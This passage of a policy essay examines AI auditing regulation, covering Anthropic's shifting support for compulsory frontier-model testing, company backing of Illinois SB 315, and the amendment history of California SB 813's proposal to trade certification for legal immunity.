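Anthropic's statements follow the groundwork argument closely. In March 2024 it wrote that it expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement for widely deployed models, but said nobody yet knew which standards would be appropriate. It wanted companies, governments and researchers to learn by first building a prototype.

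By June 2026 Anthropic had taken a firmer position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing and auditing of frontier models, following the example of aviation safety, and said that regulators should be able to block or reverse a release. An accompanying proposal would give evaluators access to unredacted risk reports and let them publish their disagreements with the developer. It would also bar them from having a financial interest in the developer and use public or pooled funding to help keep them independent.

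This counts against the simplest version of pre-emption, in which companies volunteer to avoid a legal duty. But the proposed tests cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates research and development, leaving out discrimination and most other subjects of ethical audits. A company can sincerely support an audit law and still influence which harms it covers.

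The Assembly committee also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported Illinois's SB 315. Both were large enough to afford its yearly audits, and a modest law can reduce the demand for a stricter one just as a voluntary programme can. Their support is therefore consistent with voluntary auditing either preparing the way for law or delaying it. The companies' response to AB 1, which would put state-assigned evaluators inside large developers, should be better evidence, because that bill would take much more control away from them.

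### Legal protection in return for certification

The March 2025 draft of SB 813 would have weakened a right people already had, which goes further than delaying new law. California's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged their property, the certificate would have been a defence in court, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

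In April 2025, an analysis by the Senate Judiciary Committee gave an example of how this might work. A company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the victim's family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable. The committee's staff also feared that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards.

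Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies and that independent experts could keep standards up to date. That is a reasonable argument for certification, but not for immunity. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members bring such lawsuits, pointed out that a company could already cite its compliance with good standards as evidence that it had taken proper care. The defence would therefore have made the most difference for companies that followed bad standards.

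McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a weaker protection, under which courts would presume that the developer of a certified product had taken due care unless the evidence showed otherwise. LegiScan's *CA SB813* records that a Senate committee still held the bill back in May 2025 and that McNerney amended it the following January. A Senate floor analysis from that month lists no legal protection among the bill's provisions, and quotes TechNet's complaint that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". Amendments in July introduced the milder rule in the final law, which treats an audit only as relevant evidence.

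Supporters of private certification were willing to offer companies legal protection in exchange for volunteering, but opponents blocked this. That leaves California with a voluntary scheme that offers developers little reward for joining. If few developers hire the approved auditors after 2028, legislators will face pressure either to bring back the legal protection or to make the audits compulsory.
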